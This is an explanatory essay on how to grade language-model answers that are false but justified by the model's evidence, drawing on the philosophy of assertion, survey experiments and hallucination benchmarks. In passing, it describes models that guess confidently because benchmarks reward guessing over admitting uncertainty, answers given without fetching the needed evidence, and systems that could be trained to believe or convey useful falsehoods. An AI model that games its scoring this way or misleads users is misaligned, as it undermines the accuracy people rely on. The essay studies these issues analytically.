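# Factually wrong but evidentially justified answers from language models

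## What it means for a wrong answer to be justified

A language model may give a false answer because it made something up, or because it had good information that has gone out of date. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for language models, gives an example of the second. A user asks when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model's training text ends in September 2023, and it answers Tokyo, in July and August 2021. The answer is false because the example is set in December 2024, after Paris had hosted the Games, but it is still the answer that the model's information supported.

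Suppose another model answers the same question with Cape Town, which has never hosted a Summer Olympics. A grader with "Paris" as the correct answer must mark both models wrong, though their errors seem very different. At first look, the Tokyo answer is a justified wrong answer, meaning a false answer that the evidence available to the model supported and that the model stated no more confidently than that evidence allowed.

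### Where a model's answers come from

Most of a model's information about the world comes from its training data. The developer trains the model on a vast body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well how each passage continues. The adjusted numbers reflect facts in the text, but the model has no copy of the text to consult when it answers a question.

The prompt adds to the evidence from the training data. It holds the user's question, any instructions from the developer and sometimes the current date. Many systems also search the web or a database before answering, a step called retrieval, and give the model the retrieved documents. To judge an answer by its evidence, a reader needs an evidence record, which is a written list of the training data, the prompt, the date, the retrieved documents and the tools the model could have used.

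A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives cutoffs of August 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and warns that the models may lack accurate information about anything later. Models stay in service long after their cutoffs. Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 with training data up to June 2026, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.1*, says the company will not retire it before 1 September 2027. By then its training data will be about fourteen months out of date, and without a search tool it will have no way to get newer information.

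A single cutoff date can also be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested models on different versions of the same sources and found that the effective cutoff, the date a model's knowledge of a source reaches, is often far from the date the developer reports and varies by source. A grader who doubts a published cutoff can test it. *LLMLagBench* (2025), for example, looks for the point at which a model's answers about events get worse. xAI's Grok-4 did well on events from the beginning of 2021 to late 2024, after which its scores dropped and its refusals rose sharply.

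Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models, mostly do not account for whether a wrong answer was justified. Each question has a stored correct answer, called the gold answer, and a grader, either a person or a second language model, compares the tested model's answer with it. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) includes instructions for such a grader, with blanks for the question, the gold answer and the model's answer. The grader gives 1 if the response clearly commits to an answer with the same meaning as the gold answer, and otherwise 0. If the gold answer is an exact date, the year is enough, but the century is too vague. Inaccurate extra details do not lower the score if they are irrelevant to the question. An answer that offers several possibilities without settling on the correct one gets 0.

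In truth-based grading, the grader marks an answer only by whether it is true or matches the gold answer, without considering the model's training cutoff, the date of the question or the documents the model had read. In evidence-based grading, the grader judges whether the model's evidence supported the answer.

### Judging by the facts and judging by the evidence

Ethics has the same distinction. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the word "wrong" has several senses when people have to act without knowing all the facts. His definitions appear in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for someone who believed what the available evidence gives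 decisive reason to believe, supposing those beliefs were true. A third sense, the belief-relative one, depends on what the person actually believes.

Parfit applied these senses to the case of a doctor. The blog post *Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarises six versions of it. In one, the doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to save the patient, and has good grounds for believing this, but the treatment kills the patient. A misleading laboratory result could lead to such a case. The doctor acted wrongly given the facts but rightly given the evidence. In another version, the doctor gives a treatment that is almost certain to kill the patient, and has good grounds for expecting this, but the patient lives.

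A model's answer is more like a belief than a prescription, so it matters that the distinction also works for beliefs. *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought* (McHugh and Way, 2017) describes a doctor who has to choose between two drugs. All her evidence indicates that drug A is the cure and drug B is deadly, but in fact B is the cure and A is deadly. Some philosophers hold that she ought to believe that B is the cure, because it is. Others, including McHugh and Way, hold that she ought to believe that A is the cure, because her evidence overwhelmingly supports it. A grader who has both a gold answer and a record of the evidence faces the same choice between fact and evidence.

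Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, gives a reason to judge the doctor by the evidence rather than by what the doctor sincerely believes. If only actual beliefs counted, a person could escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth for which she has overwhelming evidence. The belief standard would be even looser for language models, because it would excuse the Cape Town answer so long as something inside the model favoured Cape Town. There is also no agreed way to find out what a model believes.

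The essay in The Philosophers' Magazine considers replacing Parfit's many senses of "wrong" with a single one and stating the basis each time: wrong given all the facts, wrong given the evidence available, or wrong given the evidence available to her. The difficulty is that the significance of one fact depends on others. Whether a promise binds depends on whether the person made it freely or under duress, so "given only that she promised" is not enough for a verdict. Models raise a milder version of this problem. Given only the training data, Tokyo may be a fair answer or a careless one, depending on whether the prompt also included the date. And if the model had a search tool and never used it, more evidence was available to it than it read. A grader should therefore decide what counts as evidence before looking at the answer.

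### True or false, supported or not

An answer can be true or false, and the evidence may or may not support it, which gives four combinations. The two Tokyo entries refer to the model with the September 2023 cutoff.

| | The evidence supported the answer | The evidence did not support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Tokyo", in reply to a question asked in early 2024 | A guessed date of birth that happens to be right |
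| **False** | "Tokyo", in reply to a question asked in December 2024 | "Cape Town", in reply to a question asked at any time |

The same model could give both Tokyo answers, word for word, from the same training data. Truth-based grading gives 1 to the first and 0 to the second because Paris held the Games in between. It also gives 1 to the guessed date of birth.

Grading answers only by whether they are correct can also reward unjustified ones. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The three different dates suggest that the model had no good evidence for any of them, yet if one had been right, a grader comparing it with the reference answer would have given it full marks.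 If a correct answer scores 1 and "I don't know" scores 0, a date picked at random has about one chance in 365 of earning a point, while abstaining (declining to answer or saying one does not know) has none. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty.

Grading a model's answers by whether they are true can give a higher score than grading them by whether the evidence supported them. In a small experiment reported in *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B artificial tables that were each missing one decisive entry, which it could have fetched with a single tool call. In 64 cases, it gave a firm answer without the necessary evidence 21 times, and 11 of those answers were right by accident. Grading by truth would give the model 54 out of 64, though what it had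 seen supported only 43 of its answers. Every table had one hidden completion that made the model's answer right and another that made it wrong. This design largely explains the nearly even split between lucky and wrong answers, so the split is weak evidence of how often models get lucky elsewhere.

Philosophers call this epistemic luck. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies the idea to models that act correctly but explain the action wrongly, using a distinction from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. A performance is accurate if it succeeds, and apt if it succeeds through competence. The guessed birthday would be accurate but not apt. A justified wrong answer is competent but inaccurate, because the facts have changed or the evidence was misleading from the start.

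To be justified, an answer must have support and also be no more confident than the definition allows. In the Olympics example, the model's training text ran up to September 2023 and would have included plenty about the coming Paris Games, since the International Olympic Committee had awarded the 2024 Games to Paris in 2017. With no date in its prompt, the model had reason to answer "Tokyo in 2021, unless the Paris Games have taken place by now". The flat statement that the most recent Games took place in Tokyo goes somewhat further than the evidence supports, unless something in the prompt suggested that it was still 2023. Under the grading instructions in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, though, the careful answer would very probably also score 0, because it does not commit to Paris.

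### Reasonable errors and other errors

Justified wrong answers come from three main sources:

- Later events: the world changed after the model's knowledge cutoff, as it did when Paris held the Games.
- Abandoned consensus: the training data recorded what experts agreed on at the time, and the experts have since changed their minds.
- Misleading documents: the system retrieved a text that was wrong, and nothing else open to the model gave it sufficient reason to distrust that text.

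An invented answer, unlike a justified one, has no evidence behind it. Bang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and a model that praises its unique collections. No training text supported the description, and the prompt supplied only the shop's name. Here, "hallucination" means a claim that neither the training data nor the input supports, which is close to Bang and colleagues' definition. Kalai and colleagues apply the word to plausible falsehoods in general, which would include the Tokyo answer, though they also mention the narrower sense. A hallucination in the narrow sense can even be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a summary that mentions Chinese vaccine trials when the source text does not. The addition may well be correct, but a reader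 cannot tell that from the source.

A model fails to recall when its training data contained the right answer but it gave a different one. This is harder to separate from reasonable error, because the model's circumstances again seem to be to blame. Bang and colleagues test for it with short questions drawn from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Some of these failures are nearly inevitable. Kalai and colleagues' analysis implies that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model that has just finished its first stage of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Those errors are predictable but not justified, since nothing in the data supported the dates the model gave. A grader might be more lenient about a date that appeared once in billions of pages than about the capital of France, but excusing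 poor recall is different from giving credit for following the evidence.

Lying differs from all of these. A system that tries to mislead by stating something other than what its information supports has misreported its evidence, even if the statement happens to be true.

A grader that only checks for a match with a gold answer gives a 0 to reasonable errors, inventions, lapses of recall and lies alike. There are good reasons to grade a justified wrong answer like any other. The person who relied on the Tokyo answer was misinformed even if the evidence supported it, and a gold answer is much easier to check than an evidence record. But then the score depends partly on when someone happened to ask the question and what a search returned, and a model that reports its evidence faithfully can score lower than one that guesses.

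## Deciding whether an answer must be true or only well supported

Before marking an answer, a grader has to decide whether it must be true or only supported by the model's evidence. Philosophers have long asked the same question about what people assert, or state as fact. They call the rule for when a speaker may properly assert something the norm of assertion.

Whether a chatbot asserts anything is disputed, because asserting seems to require beliefs and intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the reply that this makes no difference to the listener. It cites Freiman and Miller's example of an airport loudspeaker announcement, from which passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it. The paper suggests there may still be a separate reason to treat machine speech differently. A grader does not have to settle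 this dispute, because people rely on a model's answers either way, and somebody has to decide what standard those answers should meet.

### Four rules for assertion

Markus Kneer, in *The norm of assertion* (2018), sorts the main proposals into four:

- Knowledge: assert something only if you know it. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of this rule.
- Truth: assert something only if it is true. Kneer attributes this rule to Matthew Weiner.
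- Justified belief: assert something only if you believe it with good reason. Igor Douven and Jennifer Lackey hold versions of this view.
- Belief: assert something only if you believe it. Kent Bach is among its few supporters.

The truth rule forbids every false assertion, however good the speaker's reasons, and so does the knowledge rule, because nobody can know something false. The justified-belief rule allows false assertions that the speaker justifiably believes. The belief rule allows any sincere assertion and so amounts to a ban on lying.

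Lackey's version differs from Douven's. According to *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), it requires that believing the claim would be reasonable for the speaker, and that the speaker makes the claim at least partly for that reason. The speaker does not have to believe the claim. This makes the version easier to apply to language models, because a grader can find out what evidence a model had more easily than what it believes.

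Williamson's case for the knowledge rule draws on how people talk. "How do you know?" is a normal reply to an assertion, which suggests that speakers present themselves as knowing what they assert. It also sounds wrong to say "It is raining, but I don't know that it is." Reuter and Brössel, in *No Knowledge Required*, report Douven's answer to the first point, which is that "How do you know?" is the usual way to ask for someone's reasons. People word it that way because a person with good reasons normally does know, and a speaker who gives her reasons has fully answered the question. The truth rule has more trouble explaining why people ask it. If truth were enough, a lucky guess would be a perfectly good assertion, and there would be no point in asking how the speaker knew.

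An invented example shows how each rule would affect a model's score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its evidence supports 80 of the answers, of which 70 are true and ten are false. The other 20 answers are unsupported, but five happen to be true.

| Rule | Supported, true (70) | Supported, false (10) | Unsupported, true (5) | Unsupported, false (15) | Answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
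| Knowledge | Pass | Fail, with an excuse | Fail | Fail | 70 |
| Truth | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 75 |
| Justified belief | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | 80 |

The table slightly overstates what the knowledge rule permits, because an answer can be supported and true without being knowledge. Someone who reads the time off a stopped clock that happens to be right has good evidence and a true belief, but most philosophers would say she doesn't know the time.

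A benchmark that only compares answers with gold answers applies the truth rule. Its designers could not cite Williamson in support, because the five lucky guesses would also fail under his rule.

### Justified or merely excused

Williamson accepts that people often make false assertions that are morally fine, as Reuter and Brössel note, but he maintains that those assertions still break the rule. Similarly, a driver who speeds because her speedometer reads too low still breaks the speed limit, though nobody would blame her much for it. On this view, a false answer with good evidence behind it is excused, not justified. Kneer reports that DeRose, Adler, Hindriks and Bach distinguish breaking the rule from acting unreasonably in light of it, while Engel, Lackey and Kvanvig reject the distinction.

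On a mark sheet, the disagreement affects only the ten supported but false answers. A grader who considers them justified passes them, while one who considers them excused fails them and notes the excuse in another column. Both would send the same 20 unsupported answers back to the developer as faults, so a sheet with separate columns for truth and support should satisfy both. They disagree only when they have to give a single total, which is 80 if the ten answers pass and 70 if they fail. That total matters if people rank models by it or developers train on it, since an excuse in another column would not affect the ranking or the training.

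The person who heard "Tokyo" still needs a correction, and the model needs newer data. The excuse view may seem to explain this better than the justified-belief rule does. But a defender of that rule can reply that anyone who learns she has misinformed somebody should correct the mistake, whether or not she broke a rule when she made it.

Turri, a defender of the knowledge rule, explores a compromise in his book *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion* (2016). He imagines that you hold ticket 117 during a long wait in a government office, and an older woman with an aching hip asks you to swap it for her 122. Refusing would be permissible but bad, because you ought to agree. A false assertion backed by good evidence might also be permissible but bad. Justified belief would make an assertion permissible, and knowledge would make it good. A grader who agreed could give a false but well-supported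 answer partial marks.

Turri himself does not think the compromise is needed. His experiments convinced him that people see a reasonable false assertion as breaking a rule, but are reluctant to say so when the speaker has a good excuse. He calls this reluctance "excuse validation". If he is right, survey respondents who seem to approve of such assertions may only think that the speaker should not be blamed.

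### How people judge false claims

Both sides agree that experiments can help settle the question. Douven wrote that any proposed rule "must face the linguistic data", and Reuter and Brössel point out that Williamson thinks ordinary speakers implicitly follow his rule.

The broadest evidence comes from Kneer's *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (2021). He recruited 1,091 people online for two studies and tested them in their own languages. After he removed inattentive participants and non-native speakers, 461 remained in one study and 575 in the other.

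The 461 participants read about Bob, who has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car. In one version she still does, and in the other she has switched to a German car. Kneer asked whether Bob, when prompted, should say that Jill drives an American car. Even when she had switched, 80% of the Americans, 75% of the Germans and 83% of the Japanese said yes. Truth made some difference, and nobody in the German group objected to the claim when it was true. Bob's position is much like that of a language model whose training data ended before Paris hosted the Olympics, because both learned something that was true but later changed.

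The 575 participants read a story in which a woman at an airport asks Carlos for the gate of the Paris flight. In one version he finds the flight on the departures list and tells her "gate 24". In the other he cannot find the flight and tells her "gate 24" on a hunch. When he had read the gate on the list, 96% to 99% of participants in each country approved of his answer. When he had only a hunch, 12% of the Americans, 7% of the Germans and 2% of the Japanese approved. An invented answer from a language model is close to Carlos's hunch, so these figures suggest that people would judge it very differently from an answer that later events had made false.

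Kneer concludes that in all three countries the norm is justified belief. He is careful to add that small-scale societies may differ.

Reuter and Brössel also tested claims that are true by luck. Maria, a watch collector, tells a friend that there is no 1990 Rolex Submariner in her safe. She has forgotten that she bought one and recently saw it there. But a burglar has just taken it, so she is right. Of 43 people, 11 thought she was permitted to say this. In the companion story, she remembers the watch and says that it is in the safe, but she is wrong because of the burglar. Of 44 people, 40 thought she was permitted to say that. Results were similar for a second pair of stories, about a guest at a costume party, where 81% approved of the reasonable but false claim and 17% approved of the claim that was true by luck.

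The forgetful Maria resembles a model that fails to recall something in its training data and gives a different answer that happens to be correct. But the two Maria stories differ in more than truth and evidence. She says that the watch is there in one story and that it isn't in the other, and the answer choices included different reasons, such as "Yes, because there is no 1990 Rolex Submariner in her safe." The comparison still seems interpretable because the gap is large and appeared in both pairs, although Turri considers it too muddled. The exact percentages probably depend partly on the wording.

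### The dispute over Maria's inventory

Turri's own results suggest the opposite. In a preregistered study for *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, he recruited 227 American adults and kept the 210 who passed a comprehension question.

In his story, Maria has too many watches to remember and keeps a detailed, up-to-date inventory. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner. She checks the inventory, which lists one. Some participants read that the inventory was right, and others that this was one of the rare cases in which it was wrong. Turri asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch. When she had it, 101 of 109 people (92.7%) said yes, compared with 19 of 101 (18.8%) when she did not. Maria had the same evidence in both versions, so the difference must come from the truth of the claim.

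Turri had first used this story in 2013, and Reuter and Brössel had raised two objections to it. First, they thought the sentence saying that Maria knows the inventory "is not perfect, but it is extremely accurate" might lead readers to feel that she should have made sure. Their second objection concerned the word "should". A reader may say that Maria should not claim to have the watch simply because she wants to tell the truth and the claim is false. That does not mean she would break a rule by making it. They compare this to a well-known test for young children, in which someone moves an object while the person who put it away is out of the room. In one sense that person should not look where she left it, because it isn't there, but it would not be unreasonable for her to look there.

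They tested both objections with a similar story in which Maria uses an electronic database that is wrong. The table gives the share of people who answered yes.

| | "Should Maria tell her guest?" | "Was Maria permitted to tell her guest?" |
|---|---|---|
| Story says that Maria knows the database is imperfect | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| Story leaves this out | 62.5% | 87.8% |

Either change was enough to turn a minority into a majority. Reuter and Brössel report 213 participants, but the sizes of their four groups add up to 224. This small discrepancy is unlikely to account for such large differences.

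Turri used a 2 × 2 design to test the objection about the imperfect inventory. About half of his participants read the story with the original sentence about it, and the rest read the same story without that sentence. He found no sign that it made a difference. He also complained that Reuter and Brössel had changed other parts of his story. One change seems especially important because it may have caused much of the jump from 18.5% to 62.5%. When they removed the statement about the imperfect database, they also added that the database was malfunctioning "unbeknownst to Maria", which encourages readers to see things from her side.

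Turri's replication therefore counts strongly against the objection about the inventory, but not against the objection about "should", because he asked everyone the "should" question. To answer that second objection, he relies on his earlier experiments, in which truth still had a powerful effect after he controlled for people's views on practical matters. Kneer's 2018 study suggests that the word matters. In a story about a woman who reads the wrong time off a stopped clock, 65% said she should state that time, while 85% said doing so was appropriate or permitted. In an early version of the story about Jill's car, the figures were 65% and 90%.

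But the wording cannot explain everything, since Kneer also used "should" in 2021 and at least three quarters of his participants approved of Bob's false claim. Perhaps people judge Maria more strictly because she could check her watches. One of Reuter and Brössel's participants said that she couldn't be sure "without checking her collection". That can't be the whole explanation either, because Turri's Maria could have checked in both versions, and nearly everyone approved of her answer when the inventory was right. Turri also attributes Kneer's 2018 results to a design flaw, and says they disappeared when he removed it.

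The experiments agree that people reject claims based on a hunch, and that a claim's truth makes at least some difference to how they judge it. They also give anyone who uses human graders a reason to choose the question carefully, since graders are likely to mark a supported but false answer more harshly when asked "Should the model have said this?" than when asked "Was it appropriate for the model to say this?" In a second experiment, Turri found that a claim's truth even affects whether people judge that the evidence justified it.

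### Whether people expect the same of chatbots

All of these experiments were about human speakers, and people may want something different from a machine. Kneer leads a project on this question, supported by HERA, a network of European research funders in the humanities. The project page, HERA's *NIHAI*, describes several studies that compare the norms of assertion for chatbots and people. In August 2026 it still listed the papers on these studies as in preparation.

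An earlier result from the same project suggests that the human figures may not apply to AI. Kneer and Viehoff found in 2025 that people hold AI and humans to different moral standards. When the fair option was not the most beneficial one, participants were more likely to say that an AI system should choose the fair one. The experiment tested moral decisions, so it doesn't show whether people would be stricter or more lenient about a chatbot's false claims.

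Many graders are themselves language models, so it matters which rule they would apply. Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on what a speaker called Robin could say in various situations. In one, Robin's evidence shows that something is true, but she believes it is false. The models would have her deny it, following her belief rather than her evidence. This belief rule is a poor one for grading supported answers. The models were not grading anything in these tests, so the result may not carry over, but it would be sensible to tell a grader model explicitly to go by the evidence.

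### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard specifically for AI systems, under which they should avoid negligent falsehoods. These are statements that are "unacceptably likely to be false" when an AI system should have been able to recognise this.

They reach this definition by starting from a ban on falsehoods and relaxing it in two ways. First, checkers often cannot be certain whether a statement is false, so they have to judge how likely it is to be false. Second, the system cannot always know either, and Evans and colleagues think it would be unfair to penalise it for a statement if all the information at the time pointed towards that statement being true. A checker should consider what information the system had, how well current AI can understand the topic, and what standards of evidence apply in the field. How confidently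 the system stated something also matters, because a statement that is more likely true than false can still be unacceptable if it sounds far more certain than it deserves.

To show how a checker might establish negligence, Evans and colleagues imagine a system that sells hats and claims that the hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The checker could put the same question to other systems built for similar purposes. If almost all of them would give a more accurate answer, or say that they don't know, the claim was negligent. Evans and colleagues don't want the test to depend on how capable the particular system was, because a company could then escape blame by using a weak one. They admit that the comparison fails if all the systems in a field are built under the same incentive to mislead. The checker might then have to build its own system for comparison.

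This standard requires more than honesty. Evans and colleagues define an honest system as one that asserts only what it believes. It is unclear what present systems believe, if anything, and a developer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could make a system whose beliefs were hard to identify. Training could also produce a system that sincerely believed whatever falsehoods were useful to it or its developer, and such a system would pass every test of honesty. Evans and colleagues also describe a company spokesperson who repeats in good faith something her colleagues know to be false. A large AI system made of many parts could mislead people in the same way, without any part contradicting its own beliefs.

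An answer can also meet the standard without being true, since no system can be right about everything. The Tokyo answer would not be negligent if the model's evidence strongly indicated that it was still 2023. A false answer taken from an outside document would not be negligent either, if the system had good evidence that the document was reliable.

Of the 100 answers in the invented example, only the 15 that were both unsupported and false could be negligent falsehoods, so at least 85 would pass. The five lucky guesses would pass because the people who establish the facts may use everything known, including what came to light later, and would find those answers true. This makes the standard more lenient than the justified-belief rule. It is also more lenient in that a false answer can pass because no current AI system could have seen what was wrong with it, even if a human expert with the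 same evidence would have. Evans and colleagues expect the standard to rise as systems improve, so an answer that is acceptable one year could be negligent a few years later.

A serious objection to certifying AI systems as truthful is that the certifier cannot measure truth directly, only whether statements seem credible to its own experts, sources and software. This hardly matters for easily checked facts, such as which city hosted the last Olympics, but it matters where the certifier is mistaken. Developers who want the certificate will train their systems to satisfy the certifier, so a system that shares the certifier's mistakes will do better than one that corrects them. The problem would probably be worst for false beliefs that most people are attached to, because neither companies nor certifiers would be keen to defend an unpopular truth. Users may also be less careful with a certified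 system, although it could still mislead them by choosing which true things to tell them. The certificate would be more accurate if it described the system as credible rather than truthful.

Evans and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They warn that political interests could capture the process. They want certifiers to keep reviewing their decisions and, where possible, cancel penalties that turn out to be mistaken. They would also let a system contradict the accepted view on any subject if it did so tentatively and with suitable caveats. These measures help, but a system with strong evidence for an unpopular truth would still have to sound less sure of it than the evidence warranted.

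The objection applies to other kinds of grading too. A gold answer is only what the benchmark's makers believed to be true, and in evidence-based grading someone has to judge what the evidence supported.

### Which standard suits which purpose

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model mostly needs to know how often its answers are true. A passenger whom a model sends to the wrong gate may miss her flight even if the error came from the departures list. Reuter and Brössel suggest, but did not test, that the knowledge rule may apply when listeners have to take an expert's word, as patients do with a doctor. Justified belief would be enough among peers, who can question one another's reasons. Many people treat chatbots more like a doctor than a peer, which favours the stricter rule. However, a truth score goes out of date because it reflects the world at the time of the test. A user who sees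 it a year later also needs to know how recent the model's information is and whether the model can look things up.

A developer looking for faults learns more from evidence-based grading. In the invented example, 25 answers are errors under truth-based grading. Ten of them call for newer data or better documents, and in the other 15 the model stated things without support. The five lucky guesses come from the same fault as those 15, but they count as successes under truth-based grading, as would the lucky answers in Bronder's experiment.

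The choice is harder in training. Rewarding true answers is simple when the facts are easy to check, and it usually encourages a model to follow its evidence, because good evidence leads to true answers more often than not. But it also rewards lucky guesses, and if it penalises a model for repeating a reliable document that happened to be wrong, the model may learn to give reliable documents less weight. Rewarding support avoids both problems, but it requires a judge to decide whether the evidence supports each answer. The model will be trained to produce whatever that judge wrongly accepts, so the objection about credibility is strongest here. It therefore seems best to reward truth by default, and to make exceptions only where the evidence record clearly shows that the model could not have reached the true answer from the evidence it had.

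Negligence is the most useful standard for assigning blame because it focuses on what somebody could have done differently. Evans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for systems that do too little to avoid falsehoods, and the people who instruct a system responsible for falsehoods that their instructions cause. They would not penalise anyone when a system repeats a misleading outside source that it had good reason to trust, but they would blame a developer or owner who failed to give the system information it should reasonably have had. If a company runs the model from the Olympics example as a chatbot without telling it the date, and the chatbot answers "Tokyo", much of the blame belongs to the company.

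## Establishing what the model had to go on and judging it fairly

Whether a false "Tokyo" is the model's fault depends on details such as the date in the prompt, so a grader has to collect them first. It is best to complete the evidence record before judging the answer, because otherwise it is tempting to notice only the evidence that suits the verdict. A workable order is:

1. Date the question. "The latest Summer Olympics" means different Games in different years.
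2. List what the training data could contain, including the cutoff and what sources of that period reported on the subject.
3. Copy the whole prompt, with any date it stated and every retrieved document.
4. List the tools the model could have used, and note which ones it did use.
5. Note how confidently the model answered, and copy any hedges word for word.
6. Ask whether the record supported that answer at that confidence.

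Here is a record for the Tokyo answer. The exact date of the question and the entries on the prompt and tools are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | "When was the latest Summer Olympics?", asked on 12 December 2024 |
| Training data | End in September 2023. They include reports on the Tokyo Games of 2021 and announcements that Paris would host the next Games from 26 July to 11 August 2024 |
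| Prompt | The question alone, with no date |
| Retrieved documents | None |
| Tools | None |
| Answer | Tokyo, 23 July to 8 August 2021 |
| Confidence | A flat statement, with no mention of the cutoff |
| Verdict | Tokyo was the latest Games the model had reports of, but the answer was too confident, because nothing in the record ruled out that the Paris Games had already happened |

Changing one piece of evidence can change whether an answer was justified. If the prompt had given the date as 12 December 2024, the model could have worked out from the announced schedule that the Paris Games were over, and "Tokyo" would have been unsupported. If the developer had left an old date in the prompt, such as 1 October 2023, answering "Tokyo" without a hedge would have been fully justified.

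### Choosing what to compare the answer with

Researchers disagree about what a model's answer should be checked against to decide whether it is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues call an answer a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the training data or the input. They treat agreement with established knowledge as a separate matter, which they call factuality. By their definition, an answer that agrees with the training data but has become false because the world changed, such as "Tokyo", is not a hallucination.

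Under their definition, a true answer can also be a hallucination. In another of their examples, a document in the prompt claims that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. A model that replies "Paris, France" is right about the Games, but it has hallucinated because it contradicted the document.

The definition is too generous for grading justified wrong answers. Bang and colleagues accept an answer if any part of the training data supports it, and a large model's training data probably contain some support for most popular falsehoods. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a body of text that contains accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya. A model that learned from this text and answered "Kenya" would not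 be hallucinating under the definition, even though its evidence as a whole clearly favoured Hawaii. The definition also takes no account of confidence. It works well as a first filter, since an answer with no support in the evidence cannot be justified, but the grader still has to weigh the evidence for the answers that pass.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring all the competing definitions into one framework. They imagine a model that has a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues think anyone who designs a test should settle such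 cases in advance by stating:

- the reference world, meaning the facts that count as true for the test;
- the view, meaning the part of that world the model can see;
- the conflict policy, meaning which source prevails when sources disagree.

A checker then splits the answer into claims and marks each one true, false or unknown. If any claim is false, the answer counts as a hallucination.

Liu and colleagues can count an answer as a hallucination even when the view did not contain the relevant fact. In their example of an open question, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model names Haruki Murakami. The winner was Jon Fosse. They describe the view as empty because the model had only its memory to rely on. Their conflict policy is that real-world facts override that memory, so they count the answer as a hallucination.

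This seems right for Murakami, since no evidence could have shown that he won. But the Swedish Academy announced Fosse's prize in October 2023, so a model with data up to September could have given the right answer only by luck. The same settings would also make "Tokyo" a hallucination.

The framework allows other settings. Liu and colleagues recommend a limited reference with a fixed version, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and how the Tokyo answer is judged depends on which reference is used.

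| Reference | "Tokyo" | "Cape Town" |
|---|---|---|
| The model's training data and input | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |
| The real world in December 2024 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Wikipedia as it stood in September 2023 | Not a hallucination | Hallucination |

Evidence-based grading should check answers against all the evidence the model had, including the prompt, and not only against an old snapshot. For example, a model given the date in its prompt might correctly work out that the Paris Games were over, which would contradict the September 2023 snapshot.

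A model's stated confidence also needs separate treatment. Liu and colleagues exclude claims like "X is likely true" from their framework unless the model gives a figure that a checker can test, such as 70%. They accept that hedged claims may need their own rules.

These problems are smaller in an artificial world, where the designers control everything the model sees. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, uses simple grid-based games, chess positions and records of software work. In the grid games, some questions accept "can't determine" as the correct answer when the model has not seen enough, such as when it has not visited a room. Some levels also contain misleading notice boards, and under the benchmark's rules the model should trust its own observations over them.

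GPT-5.5 was wrong on 0.1% of the grid questions about uncertainty, Claude Opus 4.6 on 3.4% and the smaller Qwen-3-30B on 13.2%. Models had more trouble knowing when to abstain in the software records, which run to tens of thousands of characters. So they can often recognise missing evidence in a small, tidy setting, but this ability may not carry over to the long, messy material that many real systems work with.

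### Sorting errors by what the training data contained

Researchers can't control what a model has to go on as precisely for ordinary factual questions, but they can sometimes search its training data. Ravichander and colleagues gave 14 models 10,923 prompts and collected about 150,000 responses. They traced some of the false claims to large collections of text and sorted them into three types. In a Type A error, the right fact was in the training data. In a Type B error, the data contained the wrong fact or a fact that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the right fact nor the wrong one. Types A and B can overlap, as in the Obama example.

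The types do not say whether an answer was justified, but they suggest where to look.

| What the training data contained | Type | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right fact | A | Failure to recall |
| Only the wrong fact | B | Possibly justified |
| Both | A and B | Depends on which one the evidence favoured |
| Neither | C | Invention |

The models' errors had different causes on different subjects. Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases in which models gave the wrong college for a US senator, and found that the right one was commonly in the text the researchers searched. These errors were mostly failures to recall. The researchers also asked models about famous meetings between people whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They took 100 responses describing such a meeting from each of three models and found that the two names rarely appeared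 in the same document. The training data therefore probably gave the models no reason to think the meetings had happened.

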